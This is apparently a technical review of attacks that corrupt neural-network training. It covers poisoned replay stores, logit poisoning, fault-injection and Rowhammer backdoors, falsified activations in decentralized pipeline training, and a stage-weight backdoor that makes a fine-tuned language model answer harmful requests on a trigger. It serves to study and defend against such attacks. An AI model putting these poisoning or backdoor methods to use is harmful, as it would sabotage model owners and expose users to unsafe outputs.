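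In latent replay, new examples pass through the lower layers. At a chosen layer, the software adds stored activations to the batch, and the layers above train on both. The backward pass for the stored activations stops at that layer. The lower layers learn slowly or not at all, because otherwise the stored activations would stop matching what the network produces for the same inputs.

An altered activation therefore first affects the layer directly above the store. An activation 100 times too large makes that layer's weight gradient 100 times too large if the backpropagated error signal is unchanged. Normalization layers or a cap on gradient size would reduce the effect. Drift also makes tampering harder to detect, because even an unaltered stored activation may differ from a freshly computed one.

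Planting a backdoor through stored activations is harder than causing general damage. The attacker can write any trigger into the activations, but after training, an ordinary input has to produce that trigger. Such an input can be difficult to find, as the third stage of Lu and colleagues' attack shows.

There seems to be no published attack on a latent-replay store, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on stores of ordinary examples. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) attacked the replay store of a network that detects hostile internet traffic. Each stored record holds 78 features of a connection, such as packet counts and timings. Their attacker can write to the store but cannot access the model's parameters or gradients.

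In one attack, Ariffin and colleagues gave every stored record a random wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, almost exactly the 0.52% that the network reached without any replay. The last stage of training introduced two classes that make up 0.52% of the test data, so a network that assigned all traffic to those classes would score the same. The attack thus cancelled the benefit of the store, and the network forgot the earlier classes as it would have without replay. Ariffin and colleagues describe this as a 1% budget, but that figure is the share of past training data kept in the store, all of which the attacker relabelled.

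Relabelling only some of the stored examples also does harm. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy falls as the share of mislabelled examples rises. Networks tend to overfit the stored examples, which makes each wrong label more damaging.

To plant a backdoor, Ariffin and colleagues changed the timing features of some stored records and labelled them harmless. The trained network then classified 95 to 100% of hostile connections with that timing pattern as harmless, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%. An attacker can produce this trigger in real traffic by spacing out packets, which avoids the problem of latent stores. All runs used the same random seed, so the experiments don't measure how much the results vary by chance.

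An attacker who can edit the store can also avoid a difficult calculation by simply mislabelling the old examples. Liu and Ditzler made networks forget an old task by poisoning the data of a later one. To do this without changing labels, they had to craft images whose gradients resemble those of mislabelled old examples, which requires knowledge of the architecture.

An attacker who can't change the stored data may still be able to choose which items the network replays. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who controls this selection and can read the labels and past losses of stored items. The attacker favors classes with high losses but keeps the mix of classes close to normal to avoid detection by an automatic audit. On CIFAR-10, the main version of the attack cut the final accuracy of standard replay from 50.4% to 29.3%. The accuracy of DER++, which also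 stores the network's earlier outputs and trains the network to reproduce them, fell from 64.0% to 33.1%.

The change in class mix may not explain most of this damage. In 95% of batches, the measured deviation was about the same as replacing one item with an item from another class in a batch of 50 split equally among ten classes. The attack also favors high-loss examples within each class, and repeatedly replaying the same few unusual examples could have caused much of the harm.

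### Teacher outputs

In distillation, a student network learns from a teacher's outputs, either alongside ordinary labels or instead of them. For each image, the teacher produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1, although some papers call the probabilities logits too.

In federated distillation, clients train jointly by sharing predictions instead of weights, so their networks can have different architectures. A server averages the predictions and returns the result as a target for the clients' next round of training. A malicious client needs to know only the list of classes, since it can send any scores for them.

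In *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients rearrange their class scores before sending them. The clients gave the highest-scoring class the lowest score and moved every other class up one place. With 30% of 50 clients malicious, average accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fell from 78.71% to 58.20%. Sending random numbers gave 59.90% and sending only zeros gave 55.36%, so the rearrangement added little.

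The attack probably did little harm to honest clients. The average covered all clients, including the malicious ones, whose own models the attack could also damage. If honest clients had stayed at 78.71% accuracy and the malicious clients' models had dropped to 10%, the rate of random guessing among ten digits, the average would have been 58.1%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 39.8%, close to the reported 39.60%.

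In a later paper, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers measured honest clients separately. They found that the earlier attack left honest clients on SVHN at 68.46%, compared with 66.51% for all clients without an attack. Their new attack gives the second most likely class a large score $S$ and every other class $-S$. The malicious client trains its own model normally, so that model can still identify the most plausible wrong answer.

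This version did harm honest clients. With 30% of clients malicious, the honest clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.08% to 41.15% under basic federated distillation, and from 52.98% to 24.91% under FedCache, which stores clients' predictions on the server. The attack also worked when clients used three different architectures. With 20% of clients malicious, honest accuracy on SVHN under FedCache fell from 55.50% to 35.55%, a somewhat larger drop than with identical networks. Under basic federated distillation on SVHN, the attack did more damage with 20% of clients malicious than with 30%, so the results probably vary a good deal between runs.

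The damage grew with $S$, as one would expect from the class-mean example. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, studied a system that accepts only probabilities. Accuracy fell only slightly even when 45% of clients sent the same random label for each image. If the honest 55% all give the right class a probability of 1, that class still averages 0.55 and the wrong one at most 0.45. When clients shared weights instead, training collapsed with just 10% of them sending random noise. Roux and colleagues also designed attacks that disrupt training more while staying within the limits on probabilities, so limiting the range gives only partial protection.

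Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, exploited the missing limit. Their attacker trains a classifier on public data to learn which classes the networks tend to confuse. For each class, the attacker then finds a rearrangement of the scores that destroys this information and puts the highest score where the lowest was. The attacker multiplies the rearranged scores by a factor greater than 1. With 30% of clients malicious, this clearly reduced accuracy in all three systems they tested, though only on the simple MNIST digits. The most resistant system applies softmax to the averaged scores and distills on the server. Yu and colleagues also tested a defence that gives less weight to clients whose scores differ in direction from those of the largest group. It brought accuracy close to its normal level, but it relies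 on most clients being honest.

Averaging offers no such protection when the saved outputs come from a single teacher, because there are no other predictions to dilute an altered one. If the student trains on probabilities, the attacker can at worst assign full confidence to a wrong class, which amounts to changing a label. If the student instead minimizes the squared difference from the teacher's raw scores, one very large score can dominate the loss of a whole batch. Training the student on correct labels as well gives some protection, but less if the teacher's outputs get most of the weight.

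## Forcing errors in activations inside a layer

Saved features and teacher outputs stay in storage until training uses them, which gives an attacker time to rewrite them. An activation inside a layer usually lasts for a single pass, and most training software never writes it to a file. An attacker can still change it by fault injection, which means disturbing the hardware so that a computation gives a wrong value. The attacker can briefly lower the supply voltage, disrupt the clock signal, or aim an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the chip. Some methods need only software running on the same machine.

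Researchers first used fault injection against encryption devices, where one wrong value can reveal a secret key. Against neural networks on small devices, attackers typically target either the weights in memory or the activations during computation, according to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026). Most of this work concerns finished models. In *FooBaR* (2021; journal version 2022), Breier, Hou and colleagues instead injected faults during training, so that the network learned from them and the attacker needed no faults afterwards. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), the attacker first plants a backdoor, then triggers it by injecting a fault into the finished model.

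### How FooBaR plants a backdoor

The fault forces a ReLU unit to output zero whatever its input. Breier and others had done this in 2018 by using a laser to make a processor skip one instruction while it computed the function.

In FooBaR, the attacker chooses a target class $c$ and a set $R$ of ReLU units in one hidden layer. The attacker then watches the training images and forces the units in $R$ to zero when certain images of class $c$ pass through the network. The attacker leaves the other images in the class alone so that the network still learns what the class normally looks like. The attack doesn't change any pixels or labels.

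The attack is easiest to understand when $R$ is the whole layer. The next layer then receives a vector of zeros, so its output depends only on its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. Every faulted image gives the rest of the network this same input and has the label $c$, so training adjusts the later layers until a vector of zeros produces the answer $c$. These images don't change the weights directly after the attacked layer, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its incoming activation, which is zero. Training instead changes the next layer's biases and the layers after it. If $R$ is only part of the layer, the other units still carry information about the image, and the network learns to treat zeros in $R$ as evidence for $c$.

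After training, the attacker needs an input that silences the same units without a fault. Let $w_j$ be the weights of unit $j$ in the first hidden layer and $b_j$ its bias. The input $x$ must satisfy

$$w_j \cdot x + b_j \le 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in R .$$

A black image nearly satisfies this if the biases are small, but a filter could easily block it. Breier and colleagues therefore added the condition that $x$ resemble a chosen picture $p$. Pixels run from 0 to 1, and each had to stay within a distance $d$ of the original:

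$$\max(p_i - d,\,0) \le x_i \le \min(p_i + d,\,1).$$

All the conditions are linear, so standard software can search for a solution, which Breier and colleagues call a fooling input. They set $d$ to 0.7, which lets a black pixel become light grey, so their fooling inputs look like noisy versions of the original pictures.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Breier and colleagues simulated the faults in software. Their first network classified MNIST digits and had three fully connected hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. They injected faults into the first layer while it processed half the training images of the target class. They varied the target class and the share of units attacked, which gave 100 infected networks. For each network, they tried to make 12 fooling inputs, ten based on icons unrelated to digits and two with no base image.

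The software found a solution in all but 34 of the 1,200 cases. With 25 or more units attacked, the attack success rate ranged from 60% to 100%, depending on the target class and the number of units. The infected networks were 96.9% to 98% accurate on ordinary digits, compared with about 97.3% for a clean network.

MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so an attacker who injects faults into half of one class must target about 3,000 images per epoch. This requires about 75,000 forced zeros per epoch for 25 units, or about 384,000 for all 128.

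The second network had a convolutional layer with five filters, each supplying 196 of the layer's 980 ReLU units. Breier and colleagues tested only the digit 8 as a target. The attack succeeded eight times out of 12 when it was applied to one filter's units, and 12 out of 12 when it was applied to two filters' units. With three or more, no image satisfied all the conditions, so the attacker would have planted a backdoor that couldn't be triggered. An attacker can't check in advance that a solution will exist, because they have to choose the units before training has produced the weights.

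Clean networks also tended to classify fooling inputs as 5 or 8, which makes 8 a favorable target. Breier and colleagues reply that the clean networks did so with very low confidence, whereas successful attacks on the convolutional network averaged at least 95% confidence. But most of their confidence figures for clean networks are below 10%, which is impossible for the winning class when there are only ten classes. These figures therefore can't support the comparison, though it may well be correct.

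They suggest that the owner of a network make fooling inputs for it and check whether it assigns them all to one class with high confidence. Confidence matters because a clean network can also give them all the same class. If every input silences a whole layer, the later layers receive the same zeros each time and give the same answer. In their test with all 128 units, a clean network put all 12 inputs in one class.

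### Larger networks

The equations stop being linear if the attacked layer lies behind another ReLU layer, and solving them becomes impractical for large networks. *DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to FooBaR with some of the same researchers, replaces the equations with gradient descent on the image. It minimizes the sum of two terms, one that grows as the attacked units move away from zero and one that grows as the image looks less like the original. The descent takes at most 200 steps and changes the image much less visibly than FooBaR.

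They fine-tuned three networks already trained on ImageNet, again with simulated faults. The faults silenced every ReLU unit in one layer for 90% of the target class's images. The table shows averages over three target classes, with about 3,000 test images for each.

| Network | Epochs with faults | Layer attacked | Attack success rate | Successes with confidence above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
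| VGG-19 | 1 | Early | 6.94% | 5.63% |
| VGG-19 | 1 | Late | 98.30% | 97.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | Late | 70.35% | 46.46% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Early | 13.89% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Late | 97.94% | 90.72% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | Late | 3.80% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | Late | 88.94% | 0% |

The paper's text gives 82.25% for ResNet-50 after ten epochs, while its table and introduction give 97.94%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.7 points for ResNet-50 after one epoch and by one point or less in the other cases. The extra training itself could have caused some of this drop, because the baseline was the original networks, not networks fine-tuned without faults.

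DenseNet-121 classified most fooling images as the target class, but never with a confidence above 10%. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues suggest that its dense connections make it more resistant, or that many of its units were already dead. A simpler explanation is that they attacked its final ReLU layer, which is followed only by an averaging step and one linear layer. If the linear layer receives zeros, the scores of the 1,000 classes are just its biases, so the target class gets the highest score even if its bias is only slightly larger than the others. For 10% confidence, with the other biases near zero, the target class's bias would have to reach about 4.7, a large change for ten epochs of gentle fine-tuning.

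The experiments also lack a control. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues define a stricter kind of success, in which the clean network must still classify the fooling image correctly, but they do not report how often it occurred. The low rates for early layers and for DenseNet-121 after one epoch suggest that the method doesn't work on every network, but it is unknown what share of the successes the faults caused.

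The backdoor seems easy to remove once the owner knows what to look for. Training an infected VGG-19 further on 1,000 fooling images and about 35,000 ordinary ones cut the attack's success rate to 5.33%. The ordinary images alone might have been enough, since Breier and colleagues expect retraining without faults to break their backdoor.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker can cause a fault with little knowledge of the network. Breier and colleagues point out that equipment for voltage or clock glitches can cost less than $100, and the attacker needs neither weights nor gradients to use it. Causing the intended fault is harder, because the attacker must know which instructions compute the chosen layer, when they run, and whether the current image belongs to the target class. Training on batches adds to the difficulty, since the processor may handle images of several classes at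 once.

The second phase requires parts of the finished model. To attack 25 units in the fully connected network, the attacker needs their weights and biases, which make up 19,625 of the network's roughly 111,000 parameters. Breier and colleagues suggest recovering them from physical traces of the computation, such as electromagnetic emissions. DeepBaR assumes access to the weights and the code, and its image search runs through every layer up to the attacked one. Because it works best on late layers, the attacker needs most of the network. Both attacks require knowledge of the architecture, unlike the replacement of stored images by Al-qudah and colleagues.

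This weakens the case for DeepBaR in particular. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a wrong answer, without interfering in training. FooBaR needs only a fraction of the weights. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compare their attack with adversarial examples made on surrogate models, and stress that theirs needs no surrogate and takes fewer queries. But attackers use surrogates because they don't have the network's weights, which DeepBaR requires.

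### Whether real hardware allows it

Breier and colleagues state at one point that the attacker has physical access to the training device, and at another that the attack would normally be remote because training servers are hard to reach. The remote instruction-skipping methods that the two papers cite work on ordinary processors and programmable chips, but large networks are usually trained on GPUs. Timing the attack is also difficult because a GPU does not schedule its work identically in every run. *FATCAT* (2026), a study of fault attacks on language models, found that this variation makes deeper layers harder to hit, and DeepBaR works best on those layers.

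The number of faults is also a problem. If the late layer of VGG-19 was in the last convolutional block, it had about 100,000 outputs per image. Silencing them for about 1,150 images would take over 100 million faults per epoch, unless each fault can silence many outputs at once.

Rowhammer is the best-studied remote alternative. A program reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows leak charge and their bits flip. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used Rowhammer on real machines to plant backdoors during fine-tuning. They flipped bits in weights, not activations, and the weights were in main memory, not on a GPU. Between 11 and 49 flips were enough for an average success rate of 97.8%. So few were enough partly because a changed weight affects every later example, while a changed activation affects only one. Their attacker shares a machine with the victim,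 knows which public model the victim started from, has a little of the victim's data, and rehearses the attack on local copies.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) extended Rowhammer to GPU memory in *GPUHammer*. They found eight bits they could flip in four memory banks of an A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They attacked inference, not training. While sharing a GPU with a victim running image classifiers, they caused the victim's weights to be stored at a vulnerable location and flipped one bit. In the best of 50 attempts, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%. Error-correcting memory would have prevented this, but it was off.

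The flip did so much damage because it hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number. Flipping that bit multiplies a small value by 65,536, so an activation of 0.5 would become 32,768. An attacker could use this to disrupt training, but FooBaR needs activations of zero. Flipping the sign of a positive number before it enters a ReLU would make the output zero, but the attacker would have to find that number in memory at the right moment.

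Hammering also takes time, and an activation may disappear before its bits flip. Shared GPUs could help the attacker, because programs on them take turns, often for 250 milliseconds each, and a paused program's data can stay in memory. A training job paused mid-step might therefore leave its activations exposed. No one seems to have demonstrated this, and the attacker would still have to find the activations of the right class. *ROBBIN* (2026) also notes that the bits that can flip differ between devices, so the attacker can't count on being able to flip a particular bit.

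In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a new access pattern to produce 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with about 16 in the 2025 experiment. Some of these flips got past error correction. The other GPUs they tested showed no flips, including one with HBM2, a type of the high-bandwidth memory common in data centers. They did not attack training, but they gained full control of the host computer. An attacker with that much control can edit the training code or the stored data, and has no need to flip bits in activations. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that software could plant their backdoor too.

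### What accidental errors do

An attacker who cannot choose which values to corrupt could still inject faults at random. Hardware defects give some idea of the effect, because they sometimes make processors return wrong values without warning, a problem known as silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the loss of affected language models stayed close to normal while their weights drifted from those of a fault-free run. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) also reports brief spikes in the loss, as well as invalid numbers that spread through later calculations.

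Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in the forward pass did lasting harm when they hit the queries and keys, the activations that determine how strongly a language model relates each word to the others. The harm from errors in the backward pass depended less on their location and more on the size of the gradients. An attacker who knows the architecture could therefore do more damage with the same number of faults.

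Random errors in activations do not by themselves create a backdoor. Developers often set random activations to zero on purpose, a technique called dropout, and networks still learn well. FooBaR works because its zeros coincide with one label, a pattern unlikely to arise from accidental errors.

Defences against accidental errors may also miss such an attack. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious weight updates and recompute the latest training step when they find one, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. But forced zeros create no abnormally large values, so the resulting updates would probably look ordinary. Routinely recomputing vulnerable operations is a better defence against this attack. Xia and colleagues do this for queries and keys, and their full set of protections added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. To catch FooBaR, a developer would also have to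 recompute the ReLU outputs, and the check would work only if the attacker did not repeat the fault during the recomputation.

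## Corrupting activations sent between machines in pipeline training

When a language model trains across computers with many different owners, each participant produces activations and sends them to the next machine. A dishonest participant can corrupt the activations simply by sending different values, without using a laser or flipping bits.

This kind of training attracts interest because few organizations can afford thousands of GPUs in one place, while many consumer GPUs sit idle. The companies Pluralis and Gensyn are developing methods for pooling such machines. Pluralis' *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* describes training by many parties over the internet, with the model split across a changing pool of computers. The organizer has no control over what those computers do.

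### What a middle stage handles

In the notation of Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, stage $i$ has weights $\theta_i$ and computes

$$X_i = f_i(X_{i-1};\theta_i).$$

A middle stage receives $X_{i-1}$, sends $X_i$ forward and later passes an activation gradient back. It never receives the training text or the model's predictions.

These messages are large. In *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), each worker processed 12 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time during training, with 1,024 numbers per token, so one message held about 12.6 million numbers.

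A false activation affects every later stage, because each computes its output from the previous stage's output. In most language models, each layer also adds its result to its input, which carries an error forward even if the layer ignores it. Later layers may also enlarge the error, which grows about sixfold if ten stages each enlarge it by 20%. The final stage then calculates the loss from corrupted activations, so the gradients sent back are wrong for every stage, including those before the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that an error may become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest worker appears to have caused it.

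A false gradient affects fewer stages because it travels backwards. It corrupts the weight updates of the stages before the attacker but not those of the stages after it.

### Why robust averaging does not help

Researchers have developed many defences for federated learning and similar methods, in which every worker holds a complete copy of the model. The workers' weight gradients all estimate the same quantity, so a server can compare them and discard outliers before averaging. One defence, Krum, picks the gradient closest to its neighbours.

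Large projects usually run several copies of each pipeline stage, but comparing or averaging their activations does not work because each copy processes different text. The next stage needs the activations for one particular passage, and an average over other passages cannot replace them. A small project may have only one pipeline and therefore nothing to compare.

Workers holding the same stage average their weight gradients, so robust averaging could still filter these. But an honest worker that receives false activations calculates a correct gradient for the wrong input. Suppose a quarter of the workers at each of 13 stages attack. The chance that an example gets through all 13 without interference is $0.75^{13}$, or about 2%. Robust averaging relies on most gradients being sound, but most gradients from honest workers would be corrupt.

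This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained with Krum and a similar method only in combination with their own detector, so their experiment does not show how much robust averaging achieves alone.

### Flipped signs and random noise

The first published attack on pipeline training came from Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*. (This is a different group from the Lu and colleagues who wrote poisoned feature vectors.) An extended version followed from Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. In the forward attack, one malicious stage reverses the sign of every activation it sends:

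$$a' = -a.$$

In the backward attack, a malicious intermediate stage replaces the activation gradient with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first and last stages are honest because they belong to the owner of the data and labels.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on six machines. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 40 equally likely tokens. The attack rate is the share of training iterations under attack.

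| Model and data | Clean | Forward, rate 0.3 | Forward, rate 0.7 | Backward, rate 0.3 | Backward, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 29.77 | 24.82 | 52.37 | 27.73 | 2,128.31 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv abstracts | 22.61 | 20.90 | 1,383.81 | 56.14 | 1,384.22 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 38.30 | 3,578.41 | 355.31 | 3,584.42 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, WikiText | 40.05 | 56.43 | 2,503.65 | 25.45 | 788.40 |
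| GPT-2 1.5B, arXiv abstracts | 35.34 | 28.89 | 843.38 | 23.42 | 275.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 988.80 | 3,226.01 | 104.87 | 2,064.69 |

At a rate of 0.7, the attacks ruined the model in all but one case. The 2024 text reports that perplexity rose to more than 200 times its clean value, but the largest increase in the table is about 87-fold. Lu and colleagues chose the forward attack for their later tests, citing its greater impact. It did more damage than the backward attack in all six comparisons on GPT-2, but less in all six on OPT.

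At a rate of 0.3, the attacked model scored better than the clean one in seven of 12 cases. The largest improvement was for GPT-2 on WikiText, where the backward attack lowered perplexity from 40.05 to 25.45. Lu and colleagues suggest that the clean models overfitted during long training and that occasional interference prevented this in the attacked models. They had turned off dropout, which normally reduces overfitting, because their defence compares duplicate layers and dropout would make the duplicates give different results. The defence sometimes skips stages, and models trained with it also beat the clean ones, which fits this explanation.

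If it is right, the clean models are a poor baseline. Better-tuned training would have reached a lower perplexity, and some attacks that look harmless or even helpful in the table might then have done measurable damage. The results therefore do not show that a model can tolerate interference in 30% of iterations.

### Seven ways to falsify a message

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on models they trained from scratch. Their main model was a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model. It had 16 stages of one layer each, with eight workers per stage, or 128 in all. They trained it for 5,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text, and allowed only honest workers for the first 1,000 steps. After that, a quarter of the workers at each stage could turn malicious, except at the first stage and the last two. The attackers started in groups of six.

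The table gives the formula for each manipulation and the validation loss without any defence. $x$ is the true activation or gradient vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the vector the attacker sends. Clean training reached a loss of 3.821, a perplexity of about 46.

| Manipulation | Formula | Loss, activations attacked | Loss, gradients attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, zeros | $\hat{x} = 0$ | 11.761 | 3.942 |
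| Constant, ones | $\hat{x} = (1,\dots,1)$ | 7.778 | 10.630 |
| Random values | $\hat{x} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ | 7.778 | 9.595 |
| Scaling | $\hat{x} = \alpha x$, with $\alpha = -1$ | 4.109 | 3.893 |
| Random signs, $p = 1\%$ | $\hat{x}_j = -x_j$ with probability $p$ | 4.670 | 3.982 |
| Random signs, $p = 30\%$ | same | 4.567 | 3.933 |
| Added noise | $\hat{x} = x + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | 3.892 | 10.813 |
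| Delay | $\hat{x}_t = x_{t-k}$, with $k = 100$ steps | 7.675 | 10.157 |
| Matched noise, 99% | $\hat{x} = \mu + z\,(s \odot \epsilon)$, with $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ | 7.682 | 4.176 |

In the last row, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and $z$ sets how far the noise can deviate from the mean. At the 99% setting, $z$ is about 2.33, so the noise varies more than twice as much as the real values, although Dolatabadi and colleagues call it "invisible noise". The milder 90% and 95% settings raised the loss just as much, to 7.675 and 7.677.

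For activations, the damage seems to depend on whether the message still carries information about the current text. Constants, random values and matched noise carry none. Delayed messages, which contain real activations from a passage 100 steps earlier, did as much harm as matched noise. Reversing every sign keeps all the information, and adding a little noise keeps most of it, so later stages can learn to use what remains. This doesn't explain why reversing 1% of the signs at random did slightly more harm than reversing 30%. The same happened on two other collections of web text, so it is probably not chance.

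Several unrelated attacks left the loss close to 7.7, which may be roughly the loss of a model that ignores context and predicts each token by its overall frequency. Something similar may have happened to OPT-350M, whose perplexity on arXiv abstracts was almost the same after a forward attack as after a backward attack, both at a rate of 0.7.

When the attacker sent zeros in place of activations, the reported loss was 11.761 on all three collections. A model that gives each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$. Damaged weights would hardly produce such even predictions, so zeros were probably still passing through the network when Dolatabadi and colleagues measured the loss. If so, they measured a system under attack, and the same weights might perform better on honest machines. The other activation results may have the same problem,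 but the gradient results do not, since calculating a validation loss requires no backward pass.

### Comparing activation and gradient attacks

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that activation attacks are as threatening as gradient attacks, though the same manipulation can be very damaging when applied to one and mild when applied to the other. Activation attacks are threatening, they argue, because false activations affect more of the network and because activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, which lets an attacker make larger changes to them.

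The second reason does not fit some of the results. Ones, random values and added noise all did more damage to gradients than to activations. With added noise, the loss was 10.813 for gradients and 3.892 for activations. Ones or random values of a fixed size are much further from normal when the true numbers are tiny.

When the false gradient is no larger than the true one, honest workers can largely outvote the attacker. Suppose two of eight workers at one stage reverse the gradients they send back. The average weight gradient at the previous stage is then roughly

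$$\frac{6-2}{8} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of its normal size but still points in the right direction. The optimizer in these experiments, AdamW, rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so even the smaller size matters little. With zeros, the honest workers' gradients simply count for less. A false gradient thousands of times too large, by contrast, dominates the average.

The delayed gradients are an exception, because they were roughly normal in size but still pushed the loss above 10. Random errors partly cancel out over many steps, whereas delayed gradients keep pushing in a direction that may have been right 100 steps earlier. The network can then overshoot, and the correction also arrives 100 steps late.

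How messages are routed also affects how many workers an attacker can reach. In a fixed grid, each worker always sends its output to the same partner. SWARM, a system for training on unreliable machines, instead sends each batch to any available worker at the next stage, so one attacker can affect many others. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SWARM on 128 rented computers, with 37.5% of the workers malicious in most stages. Without a defence, the attacks disrupted training.

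### How little the attacker needs

Almost all these manipulations require only the vector that the worker is about to send. To send zeros, ones or random values, the worker only needs to know how many numbers the next stage takes as input. A delay attack also requires storing old messages, and matched noise requires a mean and standard deviation, which the worker can estimate from its own output. Lu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the entire system, but neither of their attacks uses that knowledge.

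The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the architecture, the weights of other stages, the text or the labels. A worker who sends a constant or an old message can also skip the computation, so a participant who only wants to be paid without doing the work could cause the same damage as a saboteur.

### A backdoor in one stage's weights

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also controls one middle stage, but plants a backdoor by altering that stage's weights. The activations it sends are the real output of the altered layers. The victim is fine-tuning an existing language model, and the attacker wants the fine-tuned model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word is present.

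Beforehand, the attacker takes a copy of the same base model and trains only the layers of its own stage to show the backdoor behaviour. During the real fine-tuning, it adds the difference between the new and original weights to its stage in small portions, so that the change interferes little with the task the model is learning.

Ersoy and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model split into four stages. The trigger cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 80% to 6%, while the validation loss stayed close to that of clean training. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the model's safety, since 20% of replies were unsafe without any attack. After further safety training by the owner, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of prompts. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the validation loss jumped and later safety training removed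 the backdoor.

According to Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary of this work, the attacker sees neither the users' text nor the model's replies. But the attacker must know the base model and which layers the stage contains, while sending zeros or noise requires knowing neither. Ersoy and colleagues consider it realistic that the attacker knows the base model, because decentralized fine-tuning generally starts from a public one. An attacker unsure which layers the stage contains could, with extra work, prepare a change for every possible stage. The method does not transfer directly to training from scratch, because there is no finished base model to prepare the change on.

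Running several copies of each stage might also hinder the attack. Ersoy and colleagues describe one machine per stage, so the attacker's weights become part of the final model. With eight copies, the attacker's weights would differ from those of the other seven, and the organizer could keep one of the seven instead. To alter all eight, the attacker would have to falsify the weight gradients they share, and robust averaging does apply to those gradients.

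Long and colleagues propose a scheme to keep participants from stealing the model, which would also make it harder to prepare a corrupting change in advance. The organizer does not tell participants which stage they hold, and neighbouring stages regularly multiply their weights by random matrices whose effects cancel out across the whole model. A change prepared on the base model would not fit the scrambled weights. However, a participant who held the same stage from the beginning could record the matrices and convert the change to match. The scheme also would not stop anyone from sending zeros.

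## Planting backdoors through embeddings in vertical split learning

In vertical split learning, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model it has never seen by altering the embeddings it sends to the server. The attacker in the study by Ersoy and colleagues, by contrast, could prepare a backdoor in advance because the victim started from a public model.

Suppose a bank and an insurer keep different records on the same customers. A lender runs the server and knows which past customers repaid their loans. The server predicts repayment from the embeddings that the bank and the insurer send. The trained model still needs both embeddings for every prediction, so if the insurer has planted a backdoor, it can add the trigger to the embedding of any customer it wants the lender to accept.

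Many papers call this arrangement vertical federated learning. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to manage the risk of small-business loans.

The insurer sees only its own records and embeddings, and the gradients for those embeddings. It has no access to the labels or the server's model, so it cannot relabel examples as the BadNets attack does. It has to add the trigger to customers who already belong to the target class, which researchers call a clean-label attack. If it added the trigger to every customer, the model would not learn to connect the trigger with repayment, so the insurer must first find out who repaid.

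### Inferring the labels

In the simplest systems, the returned gradient reveals the label. Suppose each participant sends one score per class, and the server only adds up the scores and applies softmax. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class, the gradient for the score $s_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

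Only the entry for the correct class is negative, so the attacker can read off the label. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier attacks that use this sign and require the attacker's output to have one number per class.

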